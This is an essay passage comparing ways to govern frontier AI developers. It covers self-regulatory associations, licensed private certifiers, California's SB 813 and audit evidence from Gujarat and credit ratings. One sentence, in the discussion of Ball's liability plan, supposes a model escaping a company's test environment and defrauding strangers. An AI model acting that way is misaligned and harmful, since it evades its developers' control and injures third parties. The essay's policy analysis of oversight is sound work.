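With two firms, each breaks even on its own compliance, so any penalty is enough. With 3,000, roughly the membership of FINRA, a firm gets back almost nothing from its own compliance, and the penalty has to cover nearly the whole cost. Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen members, and the penalty needed for a dozen is much closer to that for 3,000 than to that for two. A small membership makes violations easier to notice and lets firms cooperate on condition that the others do, but it would not remove the temptation to break the rules.

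Fines also work only on firms that stay in the association. If a firm can resign, it will comply only if membership is worth more than 6 to it, perhaps because its customers or insurers require membership. If the association's harshest penalty is expulsion, the value of membership multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 6. FINRA avoids this problem because a broker that leaves loses its business.

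Real firms are also unequal. If one company bore 60 percent of the industry's losses, it would get back 12 for every 10 it spent, and would comply even if nobody else did. Mancur Olson used similar reasoning to explain why a few large members often pay for a group's work while the smaller ones free-ride.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's association required every member to adopt a code but set no penalties for violating it. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls found that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so one firm's carelessness also hurt careful firms.

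In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care programme and required all members to take part, but it could not require companies to be members. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade-association codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. She finds that such codes have emerged in industries that citizens and government distrust, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. That distrust explains why an association would adopt a code even at the risk of driving firms away.

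Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of its waste but decided for itself how much to cut. King and Lenox note that it could meet this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

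There were reasons to think that informal pressure might be enough without formal sanctions. Chief executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers in a closed meeting, managers may come to accept new values, and good firms can show bad ones cheaper ways to cut pollution. But a programme that cannot exclude poor performers may attract them, because membership makes them look like everyone else (*adverse selection*), and members that nobody checks may adopt the code on paper and make no effort to follow it (*moral hazard*).

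King and Lenox tested both views with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

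Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals joined more often, as Olson's argument implies. So did firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one model, while a second model, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, showed no clear effect.

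But members may have improved slowly because they started with harder problems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from the effect of existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect the pollution of the plant under study. The working version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and all its plants then count as members. But that pressure should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

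On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining offset roughly four years of that decline. Pollution in proportion to a plant's size rose by 15.1 percent.

These numbers deserve some caution. The working version, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the model. In the unadjusted figures, members even did better than other firms, cutting the toxicity of their air pollution, relative to plant size, by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 percent for the others. But members were larger and dirtier, and may have had easier reductions to make, so I doubt this comparison is fair.

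The adjusted comparison also rests on a strong assumption for a programme meant to spread good practice, namely that what a company learns at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. Still, neither study found the improvement that the programme promised.

Self-regulation seems to have worked better for accidents than for emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied incidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital, and found that self-regulation improved members' performance. As the free-rider example suggests, the reason may be that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, so the company gets back much of what it spends on prevention, whereas the harm from emissions falls mostly on other people.

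The association later tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox discussed the findings, the programme's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified a new security programme. From 2005 every member needed independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses that change to separate the effect of outside checks from the effect of joining. It compares accidents at members' plants and at similar plants elsewhere, before and after the requirement, using 21,741 observations from 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. Because the other reforms came only a few years earlier, it is hard to credit certification alone with any change.

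Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. King believes, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have impartial checks on compliance and some outside force, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. Responsible Care had no outside checks in its first decade, so its failure on pollution is better evidence against membership without inspection than against voluntary membership itself.

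### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

The electricity industry moved from voluntary to compulsory rules while keeping the same association. American and Canadian utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast. It wrote standards for running the grid, and utilities followed them out of professional duty and peer pressure. By the late 1990s NERC was asking Congress for the power to enforce its standards, because utilities that had once cooperated were starting to compete.

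Congress had still not acted on August 14, 2003, when power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was. The blackout spread through eight states and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. A joint American and Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's standards and recommended that governments make the standards compulsory, with penalties for violations.

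A blackout of this kind is an example of the free-rider problem. FirstEnergy would have paid the whole cost of trimming its trees, but most of the people who lost power were other companies' customers.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the standards became compulsory in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The law bound every owner, operator and user of the main grid to NERC's standards but left membership voluntary. Companies that have to obey the rules anyway have good reason to help write them.

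The United States has not had a blackout on the scale of 2003 since, but such blackouts were also rare before the law, so it is hard to measure how much the law helped. Texas offers a more useful comparison. After a cold spell shut down power plants there in 2011, FERC and NERC staff urged generating companies to prepare for winter, but the advice was voluntary. Many plants had still not prepared when they froze in February 2021, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power. NERC then wrote compulsory standards for cold weather. The industry and the association were the same before and after the standards became compulsory, and voluntary guidance had failed even though a federal agency supported it.

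### The British press after Leveson

Britain tried to make membership of a press regulator attractive rather than compulsory. Its newspapers had long paid for a voluntary body, the Press Complaints Commission. In 2011 the publisher of the *Daily Express* stopped paying, and the commission lost its authority over that company's papers. The same year, the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, and the government asked a judge, Brian Leveson, to investigate the conduct of the press.

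Leveson's report of November 2012 proposed that publishers set up a new regulator of their own. A separate public body would check that it was independent and effective, and the law would reward publishers for joining. A royal charter created this body, the Press Recognition Panel, and Parliament legislated for the reward in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. A publisher outside a recognized regulator would usually have to pay the other side's legal costs in cases such as libel, even if it won. Members would escape that risk, since a recognized regulator had to offer cheap arbitration.

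Most large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation in 2014 and never sought recognition for it, while the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither that body nor a recognized regulator. In 2016 the Panel recognized another regulator, Impress, whose members were mostly small and local publishers. No government ever brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A rule exposing publishers outside a recognized regulator to higher damages took effect in 2015, but the large publishers still did not join one.

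In terms of the example, the law was supposed to make membership worth more than the cost of compliance, but ministers never brought its main incentive into force. The publishers' objections were partly self-interested, but also principled. They argued that official recognition would give politicians influence over the press, and that section 40 would punish newspapers for printing the truth. A frontier lab would find it harder to argue that testing whether a model helps with biological weapons threatens free expression. But large AI companies have at least as much political influence as newspapers, and they too could wait for a government that prefers not to use its powers.

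### Streeck on firms that exclude themselves

Streeck anticipated this difficulty in his 1995 reply to Cohen and Rogers, where he asked why powerful groups would accept a formal role. He thought that putting them on equal terms with weaker groups "may require an effective prohibition on voluntary self-exclusion".

Streeck's argument differs from the free-rider problem but leads to the same remedy. A free rider stays out because it gets the benefits anyway, while a powerful group stays out because joining would require it to compromise. A company could have both motives. The remedy fits badly with Cohen and Rogers's respect for freedom of association, but that freedom arguably matters less for a corporation selling a dangerous product than for a citizen choosing a union or a church.

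Compulsory membership does not guarantee that members will use the association in good faith. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a forum brings together the airport, airlines, local governments and residents to discuss flights, noise and pollution. It has repeatedly reached an impasse, partly because its most powerful participants also negotiate separately with the ministry. If membership of an AI association were compulsory, the government would also have to refuse to reopen the association's decisions in private talks with individual members.

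Streeck also worried about groups that can leave the country. If the owners of capital can move, they can refuse any bargain they dislike, and the terms become "more and more biased towards those that can afford to move out". A frontier lab could move more easily than a grid company, which cannot move its lines. The lab would need chips, data centres and staff willing to go, but it could then serve American customers over the internet. A rule that applies only to labs located in the United States would therefore encourage them to leave. Labs would find it much harder to escape a rule that covers any model sold there, which is how Thomas proposes to deal with foreign developers.

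### Anthropic, Meta and the value of going first

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause fits the free-rider example closely, since a lab that holds back alone is like the firm that pays 10 and gets back 4. Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition "left it no choice", since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, but the disadvantage of keeping it had presumably grown.

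Mark Zuckerberg rejects the premise that AI labs must coordinate to be safe. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at the pace that safe training requires. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports him saying that labs face significant liability for harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe without asking anyone else to do the same. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) also reports his argument that demand pushes firms to ensure safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes his position as close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as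 fast as they can".

The disagreement is partly about how much a lab will have to bear of the harm it causes. If customers and courts make it bear most of that harm, it gets back more than it spends on safety and needs no association to persuade it. This is plausible for ordinary failures, since a business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, and the delay to Muse suggests that Meta takes such risks seriously. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe. Thomas argues that labs will discount the largest harms because a company loses nothing more from damages beyond the amount that bankrupts it.

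Liability for current systems is also uncertain. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply. Unpredictable liability may make a cautious company more careful, but it gives companies little guidance on how much to spend. An optimistic company can also assume it will win in court.

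Some firms act before anyone makes them. Stan reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would slow down, though he also called for national and international standards. Meta and xAI both signed the Joint Commitment a few days later, but this shows only that nearly every large developer will join something that demands little sacrifice.

Several proposals would encourage firms to join without requiring it. California's SB 813, a pending bill, would license private organizations to verify AI companies and grant legal benefits to companies that pass. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race, because the firm most willing to cut corners can stay out. His own stopgap of tying federal purchases to approved standards has a similar weakness, since it would hardly matter to a lab without large government contracts. A later president could also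 drop it. Thomas also expects early participants to gain influence over norms that later become law. That may be the better reason for a firm like Meta to join, since it would otherwise have to follow rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where to draw the line

Compulsory membership requires a legal definition of who must join. Thomas would begin with any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or 100 trillion trillion basic calculations. Only a few models on the market in July 2026 exceeded that figure. One advantage of this threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it.

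Thomas concedes that the computing power used in training measures the scale of training, not what the model can do. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover fewer of the models it was meant to cover. He would eventually replace it with a test of capability. He would also let the government designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules, for instance by keeping a model just under the threshold.

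Who gets to change the threshold matters more than where it is set. Thomas gives that power to the government supervisor and leaves the association only an advisory role, because members would set the threshold to suit themselves. An incumbent could plausibly want it lower or higher. A low threshold would impose costs on smaller competitors, while a high one would keep them from voting, so the incumbent's preference would depend on whether it was more worried about their competition or their votes.

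Thomas wants the threshold to include startups building new models, so that they have a say, and thinks the cost of taking part is trivial compared with the cost of training. That is probably true of fees and paperwork but less clearly true of delay, since a startup with one product suffers more than Google if testing holds up a release by two months.

On 李's account, SAFA would itself decide which firms to include, which is the opposite of what Thomas recommends. Leaving Meta out of the first round might be a practical way to start, but SAFA, unlike a government agency, would not have to explain that decision in public.

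### Foreign and open-weight models

Even with a perfect threshold, an American association could not easily admit two kinds of developer. The first is foreign companies, which American law may not reach. The second is developers of *open-weight* models, who publish the numerical values that make a model work so anyone can download, run and alter it. These developers may have no further contact with the model's users.

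Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them votes or board seats. Foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American rules or examine the hacking abilities of an American model. He compares this to foreign companies that list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help make. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but the association would exclude some of the firms it governs, and under associationalist theory it should include them all. A foreign developer with a legitimate complaint about a test would have to rely on the supervisor, the courts or its own government.

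For foreign models whose weights remain private, the law would bar cloud providers and resellers from offering a model in the United States until the association had certified the version they were selling. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still reach the model from abroad, but he accepts this because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

Open-weight models need a different approach, because their developers gain nothing by complying with American rules. Thomas would put the duty on whoever deploys the model. The supervisor would test models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for another test. A business could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under threat of penalty, that it had not retrained its copy to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities.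 The supervisor would write these rules, and deployers would not join the association. As in the electricity industry, the law would bind more companies than the association admits.

The levy on computing power would reach some of the same users. A company running a foreign or open-weight model in an American data centre would help fund the system through the price it paid for computing, even though the model's developer contributed nothing.

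This might work well for banks, hospitals and software companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. It would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to build a weapon, because that person will not consult a register, and nobody can recall a copy once it is on a private machine. Thomas wants the association to address catastrophic risks, including this kind of misuse, so the fact that businesses account for most of the use is less reassuring than he suggests.

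Thomas's long-term answer is the reciprocal system of national testing that Google proposed. There is some demand for such a system, since 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22. But governments would face the same temptation as the five firms in the example. A country that tested its models lightly would spare its own companies the cost, while everyone would share the resulting danger.

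## One association or several competing ones

Testers within one country may also be tempted to test lightly if each lab can choose who tests it. Thomas wants a single body for the whole industry, as corporatists do for other sectors. Other proposals would have the government license several private bodies and let each developer pick one. This is closer to the approach of Hirst, who relied on members' freedom to move between associations.

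### What each arrangement offers

If a sector has only one body, firms cannot choose another with easier rules. Thomas points out that American finance has both competing bodies and a single one. A company that wants to list its shares can choose between exchanges with different rules, but a broker can register only with FINRA, whose rules therefore govern at least one side of virtually every securities trade in the country. A single body can also hold its members to a bargain with the state, because a member that dislikes the bargain has no rival body to join.

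When there is only one association, its members can do little about bad leaders because they have no rival association to join. Any mistake made by the officers or large firms that control it also affects every firm at once. This is a particular worry for frontier AI, where nobody has much experience of which tests predict danger. If the association's test for biological risk misses something, every lab that relies on it will miss the same thing.

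Hirst had a similar worry about public services. He warned in openDemocracy that the "monoculture" of officially approved best practice he saw in British schools and hospitals could only lead to stagnation. He wanted pension funds to be large enough to run cheaply but different enough from one another to compete.

But the members of Hirst's associations were choosing a service for themselves, whereas a lab that switches evaluators may want a less thorough examination. Competition rewards a body for pleasing whoever chooses it, and the people a dangerous model would harm don't get to choose.

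### Ball's private governance

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, tries to get the benefits of competition without the leniency. The plan has five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can apply to any of them, or to none.
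3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. A certified developer gains protection from *tort* claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission periodically audits each body and decides whether to renew its licence.

The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from the company's test environment and defrauded strangers.

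Ball defends this bargain by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of intelligence, so a jury could hold an AI developer responsible for nearly anything. The comparison works better for fraud than for catastrophe, since a telephone network cannot itself tell a caller how to make a pathogen. Ball accepts that legislators could limit the protection, perhaps by weakening or removing it for incidents that cause more than $500 million in property damage.

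Ball wants several bodies because competition should stop the rules from growing more complex and expensive. The bodies could also try different methods, including audits by AI agents. Some could specialize in open-weight models or in small firms that build agents on other companies' models.

Ball relies on a collective penalty to discourage certifiers from being lenient. If a certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

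Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each client has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that makes the certifier lose its licence. A certifier's only client then has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its protection, entirely through its own conduct. If the certifier has ten clients, the chance rises to about 18 percent for each, mostly because of the other nine. A careful lab therefore has good reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients, or to press it to be stricter.

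But the threat to revoke a certifier's licence becomes less believable as more labs use that certifier. If most of the large labs used the same lenient one, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole American industry to lawsuits at once, and a government might well decide against it. Labs that expected this would be safest with the most popular certifier, whether or not it was strict.

### Regulatory markets

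Ball's plan draws on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the passages Ball quotes, the government licenses several private regulators, and every firm in the market must choose one, though it can later switch. Ball's plan, by contrast, would let a lab go without a regulator.

Thomas describes a government-organized expert group that sets mandatory standards and licenses auditors, who must approve a model before its release. The group specifies results and lets the auditors work out how to achieve them.

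This division of labour is attractive where results are easy to count. If certified models caused a thousand frauds a year under one regulator and a hundred under another of similar size, the government would know which licence to question. But it would learn much less about how well each regulator prevents catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a lax, probably cheaper one could both go ten years without a biological attack.

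In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill with a similar structure. A federal centre would license "independent verification organizations", and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

### California's SB 813

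California's version was at first close to Ball's plan but lost most of its force before it became law. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have licensed private certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have protected the developer and any company using the product from nearly all claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

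The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts it on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of bodies, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his plan, so the idea's main promoters had some stake in it.

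The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, first agreed to reduce the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. By June 2026 the bill no longer included the protection and instead proposed a seven-member commission to write standards. The final law includes neither the protection nor the commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations and the procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant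 evidence but does not settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

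California will therefore have approved verifiers that nobody is obliged to use. Demand might come from elsewhere. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, and a developer might choose a California-approved verifier to reassure customers or a court.

### Whether the plans lead back to one body

In April, before SB 813 reached its final form, Thomas argued that all these plans come to resemble a single SRO once their designers fill in the details. Under regulatory markets, the expert group has to check whether its auditors' results are valid. Thomas thinks it would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the auditors' work. He would rather have an SRO do the audits itself, or tell outside auditors what procedures to follow, because procedures are easier to verify than outcomes.

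Thomas objects to the small, specialized bodies in Ball's proposal. He argues that a body with two or three members cannot generate much peer pressure, so the government would have to set a minimum membership. In his view, the result would effectively be a self-regulatory organization, but without the public rule-making and agency oversight that make such organizations accountable.

This is only partly right. In the example above, suppose carelessness doubles a lab's own chance of causing a disaster from 2 to 4 percent. Its chance of losing protection rises by 2 percentage points if it is the certifier's only client, and by about 1.7 points if it is one of ten. A lab in a small body therefore has at least as much reason to be careful. But a small body has few other clients to complain about lax certification, and a certifier with one client has a strong financial reason not to fail it. A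 minimum membership would help, but it would leave little room for competition. With about a dozen frontier developers, a minimum of five members would allow two bodies at most.

The objection about duplicated work has a better answer, which is that a supervisor can repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests and penalize auditors whose results do not match. The supervisor would need some experts of its own, but it would also need them to supervise an SRO. Having several auditors also helps, because if two of them examine the same model and disagree, the supervisor knows that something is wrong, whereas with one SRO it would have nothing to compare. Ball would add that nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI, which is a reason to try more than one.

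One body could also write the rules while several others check compliance. SAFA's plan to certify outside auditors is already a step toward this. A lab could not then choose an association with easier rules, though it might still look for a lenient auditor.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor shopping comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

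*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If an auditor's report was inaccurate, the regulator could decertify the auditor and void its reports for other plants. That penalty is much like the one Ball proposes, because it harms innocent clients along with the guilty one.

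It did not keep auditors honest. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and the average payment that plants reported was about 24,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator had so little faith in the reports that it barely reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear the penalty. The case therefore does not show what would happen if a regulator regularly imposed it.

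Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly place 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under a new system for two years. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

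In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported only 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59 percent over it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

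The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the plant had not chosen them, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

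The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

The trial tested the changes as one package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A reputation for leniency would still be valuable if plants chose their auditors, even with repeat visits, and a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. They also found some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

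Gujarat still had dozens of audit firms after the reform, but plants could no longer choose among them. The trial is therefore strong evidence against making auditors compete to be hired by the firms they audit, but not evidence for having a single auditor.

The regulator later adopted part of the package. New guidelines in 2015 required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

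### Credit ratings before 2008

The credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest in a much richer market. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. The bank chose the agency and paid for the rating, so it could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and buy the one it liked. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

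Some of this was honest error, since many people with nothing to sell also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest a commercial motive. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that handled new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

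The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's in rating corporate bonds, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This counts against the argument that the ratings market had too little competition because three agencies dominated it.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect their fees upfront. An agency would then be paid even if the bank disliked its rating, but the bank could still choose another agency next time.

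### Evaluators chosen by the developer

SB 813 has the same gap. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law also requires the state to consider whether a verifier is free of the company's control. But the company still chooses the verifier, and a lenient one can expect more work. Market rates are not much of a safeguard either, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements.

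The temptation could be stronger in AI than in Gujarat. An audit team there could serve up to 15 plants a year, while an AI evaluator might have three or four large clients, and losing one would hurt. Evaluators can also depend on a developer for more than fees. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few nonprofits could afford such an investigation without the developer's help, though this does not mean that METR went easy on OpenAI.

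Central payment should carry over to AI fairly easily. In its June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. But each developer would still engage its own evaluator, so the framework adopts only part of what worked in Gujarat. Fees from all the labs could fund the pool, and a supervisor could assign the evaluators. If only a few evaluators were qualified, the supervisor could rotate them among the labs instead of drawing lots.

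Repeat testing would be harder to copy for AI models. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one was more skilled or had more time. Ball also notes that developers update their models almost weekly. A supervisor could have a second team run the same test on the same saved version, which would catch invented results. But it would not catch an evaluator who honestly ran an easy test, so a bonus for matching the second team could reward both for being equally superficial.

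Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only because the regulator was willing to punish the plants they exposed. SB 813 sets no penalty for an unfavorable assessment, so a lab that received one could keep selling its model unless another law stopped it.

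## Common rules and the risk of a cartel

One remedy would be an association with the power to delay models that fail its tests. But companies could also use that power to compete less with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs could each release their next model two months early by spending an extra 40 on computing power. If only one did so, it would take 60 in sales from the other. Each lab is therefore better off releasing early, whatever the other does. But when both release early, neither gains customers, and each is 40 worse off than if both had waited.

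An agreement to test every model for two months would save each lab 40, even if no lab ran any tests. Customers would wait longer for better models. The incentives are like those in the free-rider example, except that the firms gain from weaker competition instead of fewer accidents. A meeting about testing could easily produce both gains.

### How courts tell the difference

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less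 restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

Public safety does not fit easily into this test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The engineers may well have been sincere, but the Court would not consider an argument that competition itself was dangerous.

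The ruling still allows safety standards. Engineers can compete on price under a rule about how much weight a bridge must carry, but not under a ban on bidding. In AI, a common test for biological risk is like the weight rule, while an agreement on when to release models is closer to the bidding ban.

### Hoover's associative state

Herbert Hoover, who ran the Commerce Department from 1921 to 1928, wanted trade associations to make industry more efficient with little government compulsion. In a 1974 article, the historian Ellis Hawley called this vision an "associative state". The department called conferences and supplied experts, and the associations were supposed to carry out the agreements reached there. Hoover hoped to avoid both wasteful competition and a large bureaucracy, though by Hawley's account Hoover's own department grew considerably.

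Some of this work was useful. In 1921 makers and buyers of paving bricks agreed to cut the number of varieties from 66 to 11, which let manufacturers and builders hold smaller stocks. But Hoover also encouraged associations to collect figures on production and prices, which firms could use either to plan sensibly or to keep prices up.

The Supreme Court ruled on two such schemes. In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers with about a third of the country's output reported every sale to their association, including the price and the customer, and the association sent the details to the other members. The members also met regularly, and the association's statistician warned them against producing too much. The Court found an illegal agreement to restrict competition, although the members had never formally fixed a price. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, partly because small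 mills needed information that a large company would already have. He feared the ruling would push them to merge.

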